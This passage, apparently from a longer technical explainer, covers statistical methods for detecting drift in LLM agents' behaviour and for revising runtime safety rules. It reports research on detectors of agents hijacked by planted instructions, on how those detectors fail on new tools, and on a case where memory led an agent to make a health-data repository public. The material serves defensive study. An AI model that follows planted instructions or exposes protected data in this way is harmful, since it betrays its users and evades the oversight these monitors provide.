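The first check may be wrong with a probability of 2.5%, the second with 0.83% and the third with 0.42%. All the allowances together add up to 5%, even over infinitely many sessions, so the company can stop at any time without increasing the total error. In the sample-size formula for a probability, the margin of error then becomes

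√( ln(2n(n + 1)/0.05) / (2n) )

This guarantee requires a wider interval. After 400 sessions the margin is 14.0 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for a single planned check. Reaching a margin of 10 points takes 861 sessions instead of 185. More refined constructions give narrower intervals, but some extra width is unavoidable. The guarantee also assumes that sessions are independent and that the probability doesn't change, and it cannot restore exceptions that enforcement has removed from the log.

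### When to activate a rule

The simplest safeguard, used in OCD and LiSA, is to require a minimum number of supporting cases before accepting a rule. This delays rules, especially those about unusual situations. If a situation occurs in 1 of 100 sessions, collecting five supporting cases takes about 500 sessions. The company should also require that the cases come from different tasks and people, for the same reason that OCD requires them to come from different places in a program.

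A prior can prevent the false limit at the start, but a wrong prior can delay a good rule. If experts expect one in five legitimate sessions to send more than two emails, five sessions with two or fewer barely change that estimate, and the company has no reason to set k = 2. Starting from a batch-learned rule has a similar effect but uses data instead of expert opinion. DIDUCE can save the rules from one run and load them at the start of the next. The office agent could similarly take its first limit from the 400 stored sessions, but any errors in that log would carry over into the limit.

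In shadow mode, the software records what a new rule would have done but does not let it act, which preserves the evidence that enforcement would remove. If 20% of legitimate sessions send more than two emails, 59 sessions in shadow mode would show about 12 unnecessary pauses for k = 2. To show that unnecessary pauses affect fewer than 1% of sessions, the company would need 299 legitimate sessions without one. The rule prevents no harm while in shadow mode, so a hand-written requirement has to protect against irreversible harm. After activating the rule, the company could keep it in shadow mode for a small random share of low-risk sessions, so that the log continues to include exceptions.

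A person can reject a false rule before any session contradicts it. Someone who knows that the office writes to all its suppliers at the end of the month will know that k = 2 is wrong, even if the log covers only the first week. But a reviewer who can judge 31 candidate rules carefully probably won't judge 590 as carefully, and a false rule may sound plausible. The company can instead ask the clerk when a session reaches its third email. If 20% of 100 daily sessions exceed the limit, the clerks get 20 questions a day. Their answers provide the evidence that blocking would remove, if they read the questions before clicking "yes".

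All these safeguards rely on the traces or on people's reports about them, so anyone who can influence the traces can influence the rule. For the office agent, it is probably safest to start with a limit from the stored log, test it in shadow mode, and then let the limit trigger a question to the clerk but not block the email. The ban on unapproved disclosures is a requirement, so it would apply from the first session.

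## Detecting that behaviour no longer matches the rules

Suppose the invented office agent's limit of two external emails passed its test in shadow mode, and the company has used it for six months. In that time, the provider has replaced the LLM and the clerks have found new tasks for the agent. The limit may now interrupt legitimate work or miss new ways of sending data out. Several signals in the log can indicate such a mismatch, but each misses some cases, and all vary by chance.

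### What can be measured

The simplest signal is the violation rate, the share of sessions that break a rule. If a rule allows two external emails per session and the share of sessions that reach a third rises from 2% to 8%, the agent or its tasks have probably changed. But the rate reflects only the behaviour the rule covers, so it would not change if the agent started putting customer data into calendar invitations.

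A second signal is the share of alarms that people overturn. If clerks approved 4 of 10 paused emails in the spring and 9 of 10 in the autumn, the limit is probably too strict for the new work, although the clerks may also have stopped reading the questions. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) describes a monitor for agents in daily use that collects such judgements. Each alert has an identifier, and users label it as a true or false positive.

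The behaviour model provides two more signals. One is the probability of a new session under the learned chain. TriCEGAR's software also uses this probability to find unusual sessions. Every extra step lowers it, so the software should compare sessions by their average log-probability per step. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) uses a related measure, which adds up how surprising a run is compared with healthy runs. This approach misses a leak that follows the most ordinary sequence of steps.

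A change in how often individual transitions occur is another sign that behaviour no longer matches the rules, and it also shows where the behaviour changed. Suppose 40 of 400 old sessions reached an outside draft without approval, compared with 80 of 400 new ones. The difference of 10 percentage points is four times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But if the software tests 40 transitions at the 5% level, about two will appear to have changed even when none has.

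Detecting an unknown tool or state requires no statistics. A single occurrence proves that the model's list is incomplete, but the new tool may be harmless.

Finally, the company can compare predicted harm with observed harm. If the predicted risk is 1% per session, 1,000 sessions should contain about 10 disclosures, and the chance of 20 or more is only 0.3%. This check is the most direct but also the slowest, because reports arrive late.

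### Why fewer alarms can be a bad sign

Suppose the share of sessions with an alarm falls from 8% to 2% after the provider replaces the LLM. The new LLM may be more careful, or it may share files through links, which the rule does not count as emails. The alarm rate is the same in both cases.

Labelling the alarms shows how many were justified, but not how many violations the rule missed. To estimate the missed violations, people have to review a random sample of sessions without an alarm. Suppose that in a month of 3,000 sessions, the rule flags 60, and 45 of those contain a real violation. Reviewers then read 300 of the 2,940 unflagged sessions and find violations in 6, or 2%. This suggests that the rule missed about 59 violations and caught 45 of 104, or 43%. Because the sample is small, the true number of missed violations could be anywhere from about 22 to 126.

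The sample of sessions to review must be random. Nautilus Compass first shows users the alerts whose scores lie closest to the decision boundary, which should save labelling effort, but the misses in that selection do not represent the rest of the log. Reviewing sessions takes a lot of work, and *An Empirical Study of Uncertainty Estimation Techniques for Detecting Drift* (2023) notes that detectors based on error rates need such labour-intensive labels. Detectors that track only the inputs don't need labels, but they can't distinguish a harmful change from a harmless one.

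### One odd session or a lasting change

A runtime rule should immediately stop a session with 50 external emails, but the cause may not recur, as with a mistyped instruction. Drift is a lasting change in the process that produces the sessions, so one session is rarely enough to establish it.

One day with many violations is not enough to show drift. With a violation rate of 2% and 100 independent sessions a day, the company would see two violations a day on average, but about one day in 20 would have five or more by chance. Software that reported drift on every such day would raise more than one false alarm a month, but if it waited for a whole month of high counts, it would report real changes too late.

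*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) defines the two quantities in this trade-off. The average run length is the expected number of observations before a false alarm when nothing has changed. The expected detection delay is the average number of observations between a real change and the alarm. For any one method, raising the alarm threshold increases both.

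### CUSUM

The cumulative sum method (CUSUM), which E. S. Page published in 1954, accumulates evidence over many sessions. Its input here is whether each session broke the rule. The company also specifies a normal violation rate, say 2%, and a rate it wants to detect, say 8%.

A violation is four times as likely at 8% as at 2%, so it adds ln(0.08/0.02), or 1.386, to the sum. A session without a violation is slightly less likely at 8%, so it adds ln(0.92/0.98), or −0.063. If the sum would fall below zero, the software resets it to zero:

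W_new = max(0, W_old + 1.386) after a violation

W_new = max(0, W_old − 0.063) otherwise

The alarm triggers when the sum W reaches ln 1000 (about 6.908). After a single violation, W returns to zero if the next 22 sessions have no violations. Starting from zero, five violations in a row trigger the alarm, as do six within 28 sessions.

The reset matters because the sum tends to fall while the agent behaves normally. Without it, a long period of normal behaviour would make the sum very negative, and new violations would have to cancel that first. *Sequential Change Point Detection for PSK Modulation Switching* (2026), which applies CUSUM to radio signals, explains the reset this way and adds that CUSUM gives false alarms if the sum does not tend to fall before the change. In the office example, the sum tends to rise whenever the violation rate exceeds 4.4%.

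With this threshold, the average run length is at least 1,000 sessions. Zhou and colleagues explain this kind of guarantee as a betting game. Before each session, a new bettor joins with 1 unit of money. A violation multiplies every bettor's money by 4, and a session without one multiplies it by 0.939. At a violation rate of 2%, the average multiplier is 0.02 × 4 + 0.98 × 0.939 = 1, so nobody gains or loses on average. W is the logarithm of the richest bettor's money, and the alarm sounds when that bettor has 1,000 units. The game is fair and the bettors together put in only 1 unit per session, so it takes at least 1,000 sessions on average for one of them to reach 1,000 units.

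After the rate rises to 8%, the average gain per session is

0.08 × 1.386 − 0.92 × 0.063 = 0.0528

At this rate, the sum takes about 131 sessions (6.908/0.0528) to reach the threshold, or a little over a day at 100 sessions a day. In that time, the agent commits 10 or 11 violations on average.

The same calculation shows what a stricter guarantee or a smaller change would cost. In each row of this table, the company tunes CUSUM to the stated change:

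| Change in the violation rate | Delay for a run length of at least 100 | At least 1,000 | At least 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 8% | 87 sessions | 131 sessions | 175 sessions |
| 2% to 4% | 581 sessions | 871 sessions | 1,161 sessions |
| 2% to 3% | 2,079 sessions | 3,118 sessions | 4,158 sessions |

Making false alarms ten times rarer therefore adds a moderate delay, but small changes take very long to detect. *Trivium* (2026) states more generally that the delay grows with the logarithm of the false-alarm requirement, divided by the information that each observation provides about the change. *Many Steps into One* (2026) uses the yes-or-no version of CUSUM to retire stored memories of LLM agents. It cites the classic proofs that, if both rates are known and sessions are independent, no method with the same average run length has a shorter worst-case delay.

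The guaranteed 1,000 sessions is a cautious lower limit. A direct calculation for independent sessions gives an average run length of more than 40,000 sessions and a delay of about 120. If the company lowered the threshold to 3.2, the average run length would be about 1,000 and the delay about 50.

However, the high threshold allows for error in the estimated normal rate. If the company estimates that rate from 8 violations in 400 sessions, the 95% interval is about 0.9% to 3.9%. If the true normal rate is 3%, the average run length falls to about 4,000 sessions at the high threshold and about 400 at the low one.

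### ADWIN

CUSUM needs a normal rate and a target rate, but ADWIN (adaptive windowing) needs neither. ADWIN accepts any series of numbers within a known range, such as 1 for each session with a violation and 0 for each session without one.

The software keeps a window of recent sessions and adds each new one. It then splits the window at different points into an older and a newer part and compares their averages. If the averages differ by more than a threshold ε, it reports drift and discards the older part. The window therefore grows while the average is stable and shrinks after a change, so the company doesn't have to choose a fixed length.

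*Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) gives the threshold as

ε = √( ln(4n/δ) / (2m) )

Here n is the length of the whole window, and δ controls the sensitivity, with a smaller δ giving fewer false alarms. The paper calls m the harmonic mean of n₀ and n₁, the lengths of the two parts, but the underlying Hoeffding bound holds only if m is half the harmonic mean, which is 1/(1/n₀ + 1/n₁).

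Suppose the office agent's violation rate is 2% for 10,000 sessions and then rises to 8%. With δ = 0.05, ADWIN needs roughly 2,400 new sessions before the difference of 6 percentage points exceeds ε. CUSUM needed about 131, partly because the company gave it both rates in advance and partly because ADWIN's formula for ε, like the sample-size formula for a probability, is very conservative for rare events. Versions of ADWIN that use the observed variance detect the change sooner.

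*Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) proves that ADWIN makes no false cuts over T observations with a probability of at least 1 − 2/T, which is 99.98% for 10,000 observations.

Like the forgetting methods, ADWIN suits the office's email counts better than its disclosures, because people may report disclosures late. It is especially useful if the company does not know whether the count will rise or fall.

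### Conformal test martingales

CUSUM and ADWIN look for a change in a rate or an average. A conformal test martingale can also detect other changes if a score reflects them. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) uses this method to decide when to retrain a prediction model. For an agent, the martingale takes one score per session that measures how well the session fits past behaviour, such as the session's average log-probability per step under a fixed behaviour model.

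The software first turns each score into a p-value, which is roughly the new session's rank among all sessions so far:

p = (number of lower scores + θ · number of equal scores) / n

Here n is the number of sessions, including the new one, and θ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. The count of equal scores includes the new session's own score. If nothing has changed, the new session is equally likely to have any rank, so the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. After a change, poorly fitting sessions become common and many p-values are close to 0.

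The software then bets against an even spread, starting with a capital of 1. In Vovk and colleagues' method, one third of the capital bets on small p-values, one third bets on large ones, and one third does not bet. After each session, the software multiplies each part by

1 + ε(p − 0.5)

where ε is −1, 1 or 0 respectively. Before each bet, it also redistributes 1% of the capital evenly among the three parts, so that it can recover from betting in the wrong direction. Suppose the first session has a p-value of 0.03. The part betting on small values grows by 47% and the part betting on large ones shrinks by 47%, so the total is still 1. If the second session also has a p-value of 0.03, the total rises to 1.15, because more money is now in the right place. It takes about 15 such sessions in a row to reach 100.

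The alarm sounds when the capital reaches a threshold c. If all orders of the sessions are equally likely, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1/c. Setting c = 100 therefore limits that probability to 1%, however long the monitor runs and whatever the distribution of scores.

This version detects changes more slowly the longer it runs, because the capital shrinks while nothing changes and must recover after a change before it can trigger an alarm. Vovk and colleagues therefore also use a CUSUM version, which divides the capital by its lowest earlier value and raises an alarm when the ratio reaches c. If nothing changes, the CUSUM version runs for an average of at least c observations before a false alarm, but it does not limit the chance of ever raising one.

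The methods were tested on wine quality data, using prediction models trained on white wines. The test data began with other white wines and then switched to red ones. With a threshold of 10,000, the CUSUM version had a median delay of 29 red wines when the score was the distance to the most similar wine in the training data. The median delay was 55 when the score was the signed error of a neural network. It was 721 with the absolute error of another model, and in at least a quarter of those simulations no alarm came within 1,000 red wines. Switching from CUSUM to the closely related Shiryaev–Roberts method made much less difference than changing the score.

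The fastest score did not use wine quality, so it would also raise an alarm about a change that does not affect the predictions. In some runs with slower scores, the capital stopped growing because the red wines had become part of the past data that new wines were compared with. A new kind of leak could similarly become part of the office monitor's comparison data before the monitor raised an alarm.

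If a monitor's score is chosen in advance, a narrow score, such as the number of external emails, is sensitive to one change but misses others, while a broad score reacts more slowly to each. Zhou and colleagues' software instead learns from past observations which feature seems to have changed, then checks that feature in the next observation against a fixed calibration set from before the change. In their experiments, as few as 30 calibration examples kept false alarms under control. On three real datasets, one of them from an AI system that writes clinical notes, the adaptive monitors detected changes faster than fixed ones with the same false-alarm level.

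### When sessions depend on one another

CUSUM's guarantee fails if violations come in clusters. Suppose the office agent's violation rate is still 2%, but violations come in runs of five because clerks repeat the same task. Each run adds 5 × 1.386 = 6.93 to the sum, which is enough to trigger an alarm by itself. A run starts once every 250 sessions on average, so the software raises about one false alarm per 250 sessions, instead of the calculated maximum of one per 1,000.

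ADWIN has the same weakness because the Hoeffding bound assumes independent observations. The newer part of ADWIN's window can have a high average only because it contains a cluster. Conformal test martingales require exchangeable sessions, meaning that their order carries no information. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) makes the stronger assumption that they are independent.

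In *The Premise Is the Problem*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how badly such a martingale can fail. They studied models that forecast the next 96 values of a time series at every step. Two consecutive forecasts share 95 of the 96 values they are checked against, so their errors are closely related. In a simulation with no real change, at most 3 of 60 runs should have raised a false alarm. Two or three did when every forecast was checked against fresh values, but 58 or 59 did when consecutive forecasts shared values. Using only every 96th forecast restored the guaranteed limit on false alarms in the simulation where the model already had the correct parameters. On real data, it sharply reduced alarms but did not guarantee a limit.

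An office could create the same overlap by accident if its software sends a monitor the violation rate for the past seven days every day, because consecutive values would share six days. The software should send each day's own count instead. Even then, days may depend on one another, for example if the same task continues all week.

Han and colleagues also found that a monitor that uses a model's errors can miss a lasting change if the model keeps learning. In one test, the model adapted to the change within 96 steps, so its errors became small again, while the errors of the original, frozen model remained high. A company that updates its behaviour model after every session should therefore keep a frozen copy and monitor sessions against it.

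*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) gives a guarantee that does not need independence. It requires only that the expected loss at every step, given everything observed so far, stays within the tolerated level. This allows some dependence, but not the clusters in the office example. If runs average five violations, a violation is followed by another about 80% of the time, far above the normal rate of 2%.

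In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, published in June, Xie (2026) proposes treating dependence between interactions as part of normal behaviour. Each interaction consists of the prompt or context, the response, and any feedback from a user or tool. Earlier interactions can influence each of these. Monitoring software converts each interaction to a score, calculates a statistic from all the scores so far, and raises an alarm the first time the statistic exceeds a threshold.

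For such data, Xie suggests looking for a change in the distribution of the next score given the past. In the office example, a second violation right after the first is weak evidence of drift, because violations normally come in clusters. The start of a new cluster is stronger evidence, so the software should check whether clusters start more often than once every 250 sessions. But the company would need enough data to learn how sessions depend on one another. Xie's paper is a discussion without experiments, so it shows how to formulate the problem but not how well a monitor would work.

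*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that quality in long LLM conversations began to decline at the first turn, which left no stable period from which to learn normal behaviour. The study then removed this background decline, added drift on purpose, and applied detection rules developed on GPT-4o-mini to two other models. CUSUM detected 6 of 18 drifting conversations with one model and 1 of 18 with the other. A simple threshold on another measure flagged 11 and 16 of 18, but it also flagged 6 and 3 of the 12 conversations without drift. The samples are small, but the results do not support reusing one model's thresholds on another.

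### Measuring how much a test varies by itself

Real sessions change when the clerks' tasks change, even if the agent doesn't. To check whether the agent itself has changed, the company can give the old and new versions the same questions. But an LLM often answers the same question differently each time, even when it hasn't changed.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measured this variation before looking for drift. The October study used two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B. One set of 30 questions tested whether a model declines resources or powers its task doesn't need, and another 30 tested whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each question was worded in six ways. A third set contained 35 harmful requests. Another LLM classified every answer.

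Every version of a model answered all the questions twice, so any difference between its two sets of answers was due to chance. On the questions about resources, the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of 40 comparisons, which is exactly the expected 5%. On the other two sets of questions, it excluded zero in 1 of 40 and 0 of 40. This is good evidence that the intervals have about the right width. The office could test its drift monitor in a similar way by running it on two random halves of the same week's sessions.

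Kaplan then calculated the smallest drift that the test would detect 80% of the time at the 5% level. It equals 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the 5% level plus 0.84 for the 80%). In typical comparisons, it was:

| Model and setting | Resources | Being stopped or modified | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen with step-by-step reasoning | 2.5 to 3.2 points | 5.2 to 5.7 points | 11.1 to 14.7 points |
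| Qwen without reasoning | 6.5 to 8.0 points | 8.6 to 8.7 points | 21.7 to 23.3 points |
| Llama | 8.3 to 10.8 points | 7.6 to 11.3 points | 19.6 to 20.5 points |

A tester needs four times as many questions to halve the smallest detectable drift. A better classifier would help little, because the classifier caused only 2% to 16% of the variation, while the models' own randomness caused most of the rest. Detecting changes in rare behaviour takes even more data. A study needs about 4,000 independent answers from each version to distinguish a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% with the same reliability.

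Kaplan created known amounts of drift by training models on medical advice, part of which was subtly harmful. With reasoning, Qwen scored 1.2 points lower on the resource questions after training on advice that was 75% harmful than after training on correct advice alone, a difference within the noise. Without reasoning, it scored 30.4 points lower. A test in one setting can therefore miss a large change that appears in another.

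The study tested two small models with chat questions rather than tasks that use tools. The questions also look like tests, so a more capable model might recognise them and behave better than in daily use. Running the same model on different servers changed the scores by up to about 3 points, so a company comparing two versions should run both on the same server.

### Detectors when attacks are rare and tools are new

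Some monitors count alarms from a learned detector instead of violations of a fixed rule. If the detector works differently on new data, the alarm count can change even when the danger has not.

Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested this in October with detectors that read a session's finished trace and flag the session if planted instructions have taken over the agent. They trained most of the detectors on AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 synthetic sessions with 103 tools. They set each detector's threshold to flag 80% of the hijacked sessions in the training data.

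One detector combined the number of calls to each tool with general features such as session length. It ranked a random hijacked session above a random normal one 87.9% of the time. On test data in which about half of the sessions were hijacked, it flagged 77.1% of the hijacked sessions and 19.2% of the others. As with SAFETYDRIFT, most alerts would be false if violations were rare. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, only 7.6% of alerts would be correct.

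The detector's precision also depends on how closely the harmless sessions resemble attacks. At the same attack rate, precision was 11.7% when all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% when all were hard to tell from attacks. If the office's clerks start using the agent for unusual but legitimate tasks more often, the share of overturned alarms may rise even though the agent is as safe as before.

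Abbasi and colleagues tested the effect of unseen tools by hiding a growing share of the tool names at test time. They compared the combined detector with one that used only the general features and with a neural network that used the order of the tool calls. The table shows how often each detector ranked a hijacked session above a normal one, where random guessing would score 50%.

| Share of tool calls with a known tool | General features only | Combined | Sequence network |
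|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 83.0% | 87.9% | 93.6% |
| 0% | 83.0% | 78.7% | 67.4% |

The ranking of the three detectors reversed. The combined detector lost its advantage over the general features when about half of the calls used known tools. The sequence network's false-positive rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. A CUSUM that counted the network's alarms would report drift almost immediately, although the sessions differed only in their missing tool names.

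The cause was the placeholder for an unknown tool, which the network had never received as input during training. Randomly replacing 20% of the tools with this placeholder during training kept the false-positive rate between 5.3% and 7.0%, but the ranking score still fell from 94.3% to 79.4%. New tools can also make a detector miss hijacked sessions. A detector that read the full text of each step flagged about 80% of these sessions on familiar data, but only 34.5% when all the banking sessions and tools were new.

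The last test used recorded sessions from AgentDojo, a different benchmark. Every detector trained on AgentDrift ranked these sessions about as well as chance, scoring between 47.3% and 52.0%. The same kinds of detectors scored between 74.1% and 99.6% when the researchers trained them on other AgentDojo tasks, so detectors could learn to tell hijacked sessions from normal ones. The best detector trained on AgentDojo relied on the words in the traces. Five fixed attack phrases occurred in 99.6% of the hijacked AgentDojo sessions and in none of the normal ones, which suggests that this detector had learned to recognise the benchmark's wording.

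AlignmentCheck, an existing monitor that was not trained on AgentDojo or AgentDrift, asks an LLM whether each action pursues a goal the user did not set. With Llama 3.3 70B, it scored 93.0% on AgentDojo, but at an attack rate of 2%, only 9.6% of its alerts would be correct. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, that share was 32.0% on AgentDojo and 5.4% on AgentDrift.

These results are strong evidence that a detector's threshold needs to be checked on local sessions before it is used with new tools. They are weaker evidence about how quickly detectors fail in practice, because AgentDrift is synthetic and the tool names were removed artificially. The researchers also tested only one pair of benchmarks, with 392 normal AgentDojo sessions.

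### When the set of tools changes

The methods so far assume that the same kinds of events keep occurring and only their frequencies change. Process mining, which reconstructs workflows from event logs, usually makes this assumption too. Darbari, Salavati and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mining the Self-Rewriting System* that the assumption fails for systems that add, modify and remove their own tools.

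If the office agent replaces its email tool with one tool that sends messages and another that shares links, transitions to the old tool drop to zero, and the learned chain has no probabilities for transitions to the new tools. The frequencies would look the same if the company had only renamed the tool and split it in two. A tool can also keep its name but change its effect. If the tool for reading a customer record starts to return the whole file, the risk increases but the sequence of tool names stays the same.

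One simple signal is the Jaccard distance between the old and new lists of tools, which is 1 minus the number of tools on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The office agent had four tools and now has five, three of which it had before. The two lists contain six different tools, so the distance is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. This measures how much the list has changed, but not whether the new tools are dangerous.

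Darbari and colleagues add that the system itself may have caused the drift. An agent may write a new procedure, store it, and later retrieve it as guidance, which changes the agent's actions. The resulting traces become training data for the next behaviour model. Waiting for more data does not necessarily help, because the new data come from a system that has changed itself again.

Several alarms may also be hard to interpret separately. Suppose one alarm detects a change in the mix of tools an agent uses, and another detects a change in the mix of documents it retrieves. Under cause A, either both alarms sound or neither does, with equal probability. Under cause B, exactly one sounds, and it is equally likely to be either. Each alarm sounds half of the time under both causes, so the software has to record which alarms sound together to distinguish the causes.

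Darbari and colleagues' paper sets out a research agenda and proposes benchmarks, but has no experiments on how often tool changes defeat existing methods. Abbasi and colleagues' results support the concern about new tools and suggest a partial remedy. Missing tool names did not affect general features such as session length, and AlignmentCheck, which assesses an action's purpose, worked on tools from both benchmarks.

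The company could therefore describe events by their effect, such as "reads customer data" or "sends data outside", and learn transitions between these categories. A new tool for sharing links would then count towards the same limit as an email. This works only if someone assigns each new tool to the right category before the agent uses it, and rechecks the category whenever the tool changes.

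## Revising the rules after a change

A drift alarm shows that the sessions have changed, but the right response depends on the cause. Suppose the invented office agent now reaches a third external email in 8% of sessions instead of 2%. If the clerks have started writing to suppliers, the company should re-estimate the limit k. If planted instructions are making the agent forward emails, a higher limit would let it forward more of them.

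### Finding the cause

| Cause | Evidence for it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| New LLM | The change starts on the day of the replacement and affects all clerks, and old tasks give new results | Test the new version, then re-estimate probabilities from its own sessions |
| Changed tool | Only sessions that use the tool differ, and the same call returns something else | Reclassify the tool and update the states |
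| New tasks | The clerks' requests differ, but old tasks still give the old results | Confirm that the work is allowed, then re-estimate the limit |
| Accumulated memory | The change grows gradually, differs between clerks and disappears when the memory is empty | Remove or restrict the memory and leave the rule alone |
| Logging fault | The log disagrees with another record, such as the mail server's | Repair the log and leave the faulty sessions out of all estimates |
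| Attack | The affected sessions read the same content or write to the same unfamiliar address | Stop the emails, keep the traces as evidence and never learn normal behaviour from them |

The company should check the log first, because all the other checks rely on it. It should then look for an attack before it re-estimates anything.

A replacement of the LLM is the most ordinary cause, and the date of the replacement is easy to compare with the log. But if the company also updated the email tool that week, the date cannot separate the two. A better test is to rerun old tasks in an environment where emails go nowhere, changing one thing at a time. Suppose the company does this with the tasks from its 400 stored sessions, and the provider still offers the old LLM. The share of sessions that reach a third email might be:

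| | Empty memory | Current memory |
|---|---|---|
| Old LLM | 2% | 2% |
| New LLM | 3% | 8% |

Most of the increase here comes from the combination of the new LLM and the stored preferences. The new LLM acts on preferences that the old one ignored, so clearing the memory would help even though the problem began when the LLM was replaced.

### Drift caused by memory

An agent with long-term memory stores facts about its users and rereads them in later sessions. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, tested whether personal preferences in this memory affect unrelated professional work. In one example, an agent whose memory mentions that a user skims novels may choose "quick" instead of "comprehensive" validation before merging a large product catalogue, although the user's reading habits are no reason to do so.

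The researchers ran 105 such scenarios on eight models. They ran each scenario with no memory, with neutral memories, and with memories that reflected a trait such as impatience or thrift. The share of critical settings that switched from their no-memory value to a worse one was 5% to 12% with the neutral memories and 38% to 83% with the trait memories. The neutral memories are an important control because any additional text can change what an LLM does.

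These rates describe a worst case, because an LLM rewrote the scenarios over several attempts to maximize the effect on GPT-5.2. The researchers also swapped memories between scenarios so that the memories no longer shared words with the task or the tool's settings. The excess over neutral memories fell from 74 to 63 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from 43 to 18 for GPT-5.4. The effect therefore persists without matching words, but its size in ordinary use is unknown.

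An LLM-based scanner flagged 608 of 6,062 public tools as susceptible to drift. Dabas and colleagues tried to cause drift in 50 flagged and 50 unflagged tools, and succeeded with 42 of the flagged tools and 3 of the unflagged ones. If those rates hold for the rest, about 840 of the tools are susceptible, and the scanner missed about 330 of them. In one successful test, the agent made a code repository public even though the repository was subject to health-privacy law.

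A Markov chain over tool names would not detect this change, because the agent calls the same tool as before. Re-estimating a rule from the affected sessions would make the problem worse, since "public" would soon count as normal. The researchers found that neither warnings in the prompt nor filters for irrelevant memories fully solved the problem. A requirement that checks the setting itself, such as "Repositories with health data stay private", works regardless of what caused the change.

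### Editing a rule from its mistakes

If the diagnosis shows that the rule itself is wrong, someone has to change it. *AutoSpec* automates part of this work for rules written in AgentSpec. It starts with an expert's rules and revises them using traces that people have marked safe or unsafe, for example by approving or rejecting an action.

In each round, the software replays the traces through the current rules and collects the unsafe traces they missed and the safe ones they flagged. It then uses inductive logic programming to search for a short logical condition that is true of every missed unsafe trace and false of every flagged safe one. The search can use only predicates from an existing library, which contains 16 to 24 per domain.

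The software turns the predicates it finds into edits:

| Edit | Effect |
|---|---|
| Add a condition that must also be true | The rule flags less |
| Add an exception | The rule flags less |
| Remove a condition | The rule flags more |
| Add an alternative condition | The rule flags more |

It can combine several edits, because an edit that catches a missed trace may create new false alarms. It scores each candidate on the labelled traces and keeps the one with the highest F1, provided that it improves on the current rules. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged traces that are unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe traces that the rules flag):

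F1 = 2 · TP / (2 · TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of unsafe traces flagged, FP is the number of false alarms, and FN is the number of unsafe traces missed. The process ends when no candidate scores higher, the score reaches a target, or no rounds remain.

The paper's worked example starts with 10 unsafe traces, 15 safe traces and a rule that flags every network call. The rule catches nine of the unsafe traces, but its false alarms include nine scripts that run a package manager (a program that installs software). The search finds the predicate that these scripts share, and the system adds it to the rule as an exception. Precision rises to 0.75, which implies that three of the 12 traces the rule still flags are false alarms.

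The missed trace is a script that steals credentials. It reaches the network by starting another program, so the predicate for network calls is false. In the second round, the search finds that the script reads credentials and contacts an outside host. The revised rule flags a trace if

(network call and not package manager) or (reads credentials and contacts an outside host)

It now catches all 10 unsafe traces. If the new part adds no false alarms, F1 rises from 0.82 to 0.87.

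The rules check one event at a time, so both new predicates must be true of the same event. But the script in this example reads the credentials at one step and contacts the host at another, so the new part would miss it unless one predicate takes earlier events into account, which the developers say is possible. The office agent also reads a customer record and sends an email in separate steps, so its rule would need a predicate such as "sends an email after reading a customer record".

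The exception also creates a risk, because a malicious script that uses a package manager to send data out is now exempt from the first part of the rule. The software would detect this only from a labelled example.

### How strong AutoSpec's results are

The developers used 191 traces of agents running code, 91 of which were unsafe, and 100 household traces, 52 of which were unsafe. They compared the revised rules with the expert's original rules, an LLM that classified traces after seeing five examples of each class, a version of AutoSpec without inductive logic programming, and random edits.

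| Method | Code: F1 | Code: false alarms / misses | Household: F1 | Household: false alarms / misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's rules | 0.698 | 31 / 1 | 0.493 | 0 / 35 |
| LLM classifier | 0.813 | 0 / 12 | 0.881 | 9 / 4 |
| Without logic programming | 0.480 | 0 / 26 | 0.667 | 0 / 26 |
| Random edits | 0.692 | 32 / 1 | 0.493 | 0 / 35 |
| AutoSpec | 0.980 | 2 / 0 | 0.933 | 4 / 3 |

The household figures contradict the paper's claim that these results come from held-out traces, which the software had not used to revise the rules. The revised rules missed 3 unsafe traces and caught 94.2%, which is 49 of 52, and the whole household dataset contains only 52 unsafe traces. Every other household row also adds up to 52.

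In the code results, the revised rules caught 48 unsafe traces and missed none, but all the other rows imply 38 unsafe traces, so the comparison does not use a single test set. The scores of 0.980 and 0.933 are also identical to those the paper reports for the traces used in the revision, so they most likely measure how well the rules fit those traces.

The safe code traces may also have been too easy to tell apart from the unsafe ones. The developers had an LLM write harmless programs that resembled the unsafe ones but avoided the security predicates. Rules built from those predicates should separate such programs from unsafe ones more easily than they would separate real office work.

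In a separate, more informative transfer test, the developers learned rules from a random 70% of the traces and tested them on the other 30%. F1 fell from 0.973 to 0.957 for code and from 0.889 to 0.842 for household tasks. This is reasonable evidence that the rules work on similar new traces, although the household score depends on only three or six errors in 30 traces.

A random split contains no change over time, although the developers describe the 30% as future tasks. Both parts come from the same agents, tools and kinds of task. The unsafe code traces cover 25 risk categories with at most four traces each, so most test traces probably resembled a trace in the other part. To test adaptation to change, the developers would have to learn rules from sessions before a new LLM or tool was introduced and test them on later ones.

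There is better evidence that people can read the rules. Ten practitioners rated how easily they could modify each method, giving the rules 4.83 out of 5 and the LLM classifier 2.73. A reviewer can read the package-manager exception and reject it before an attack occurs.

### Numbers, states and specifications

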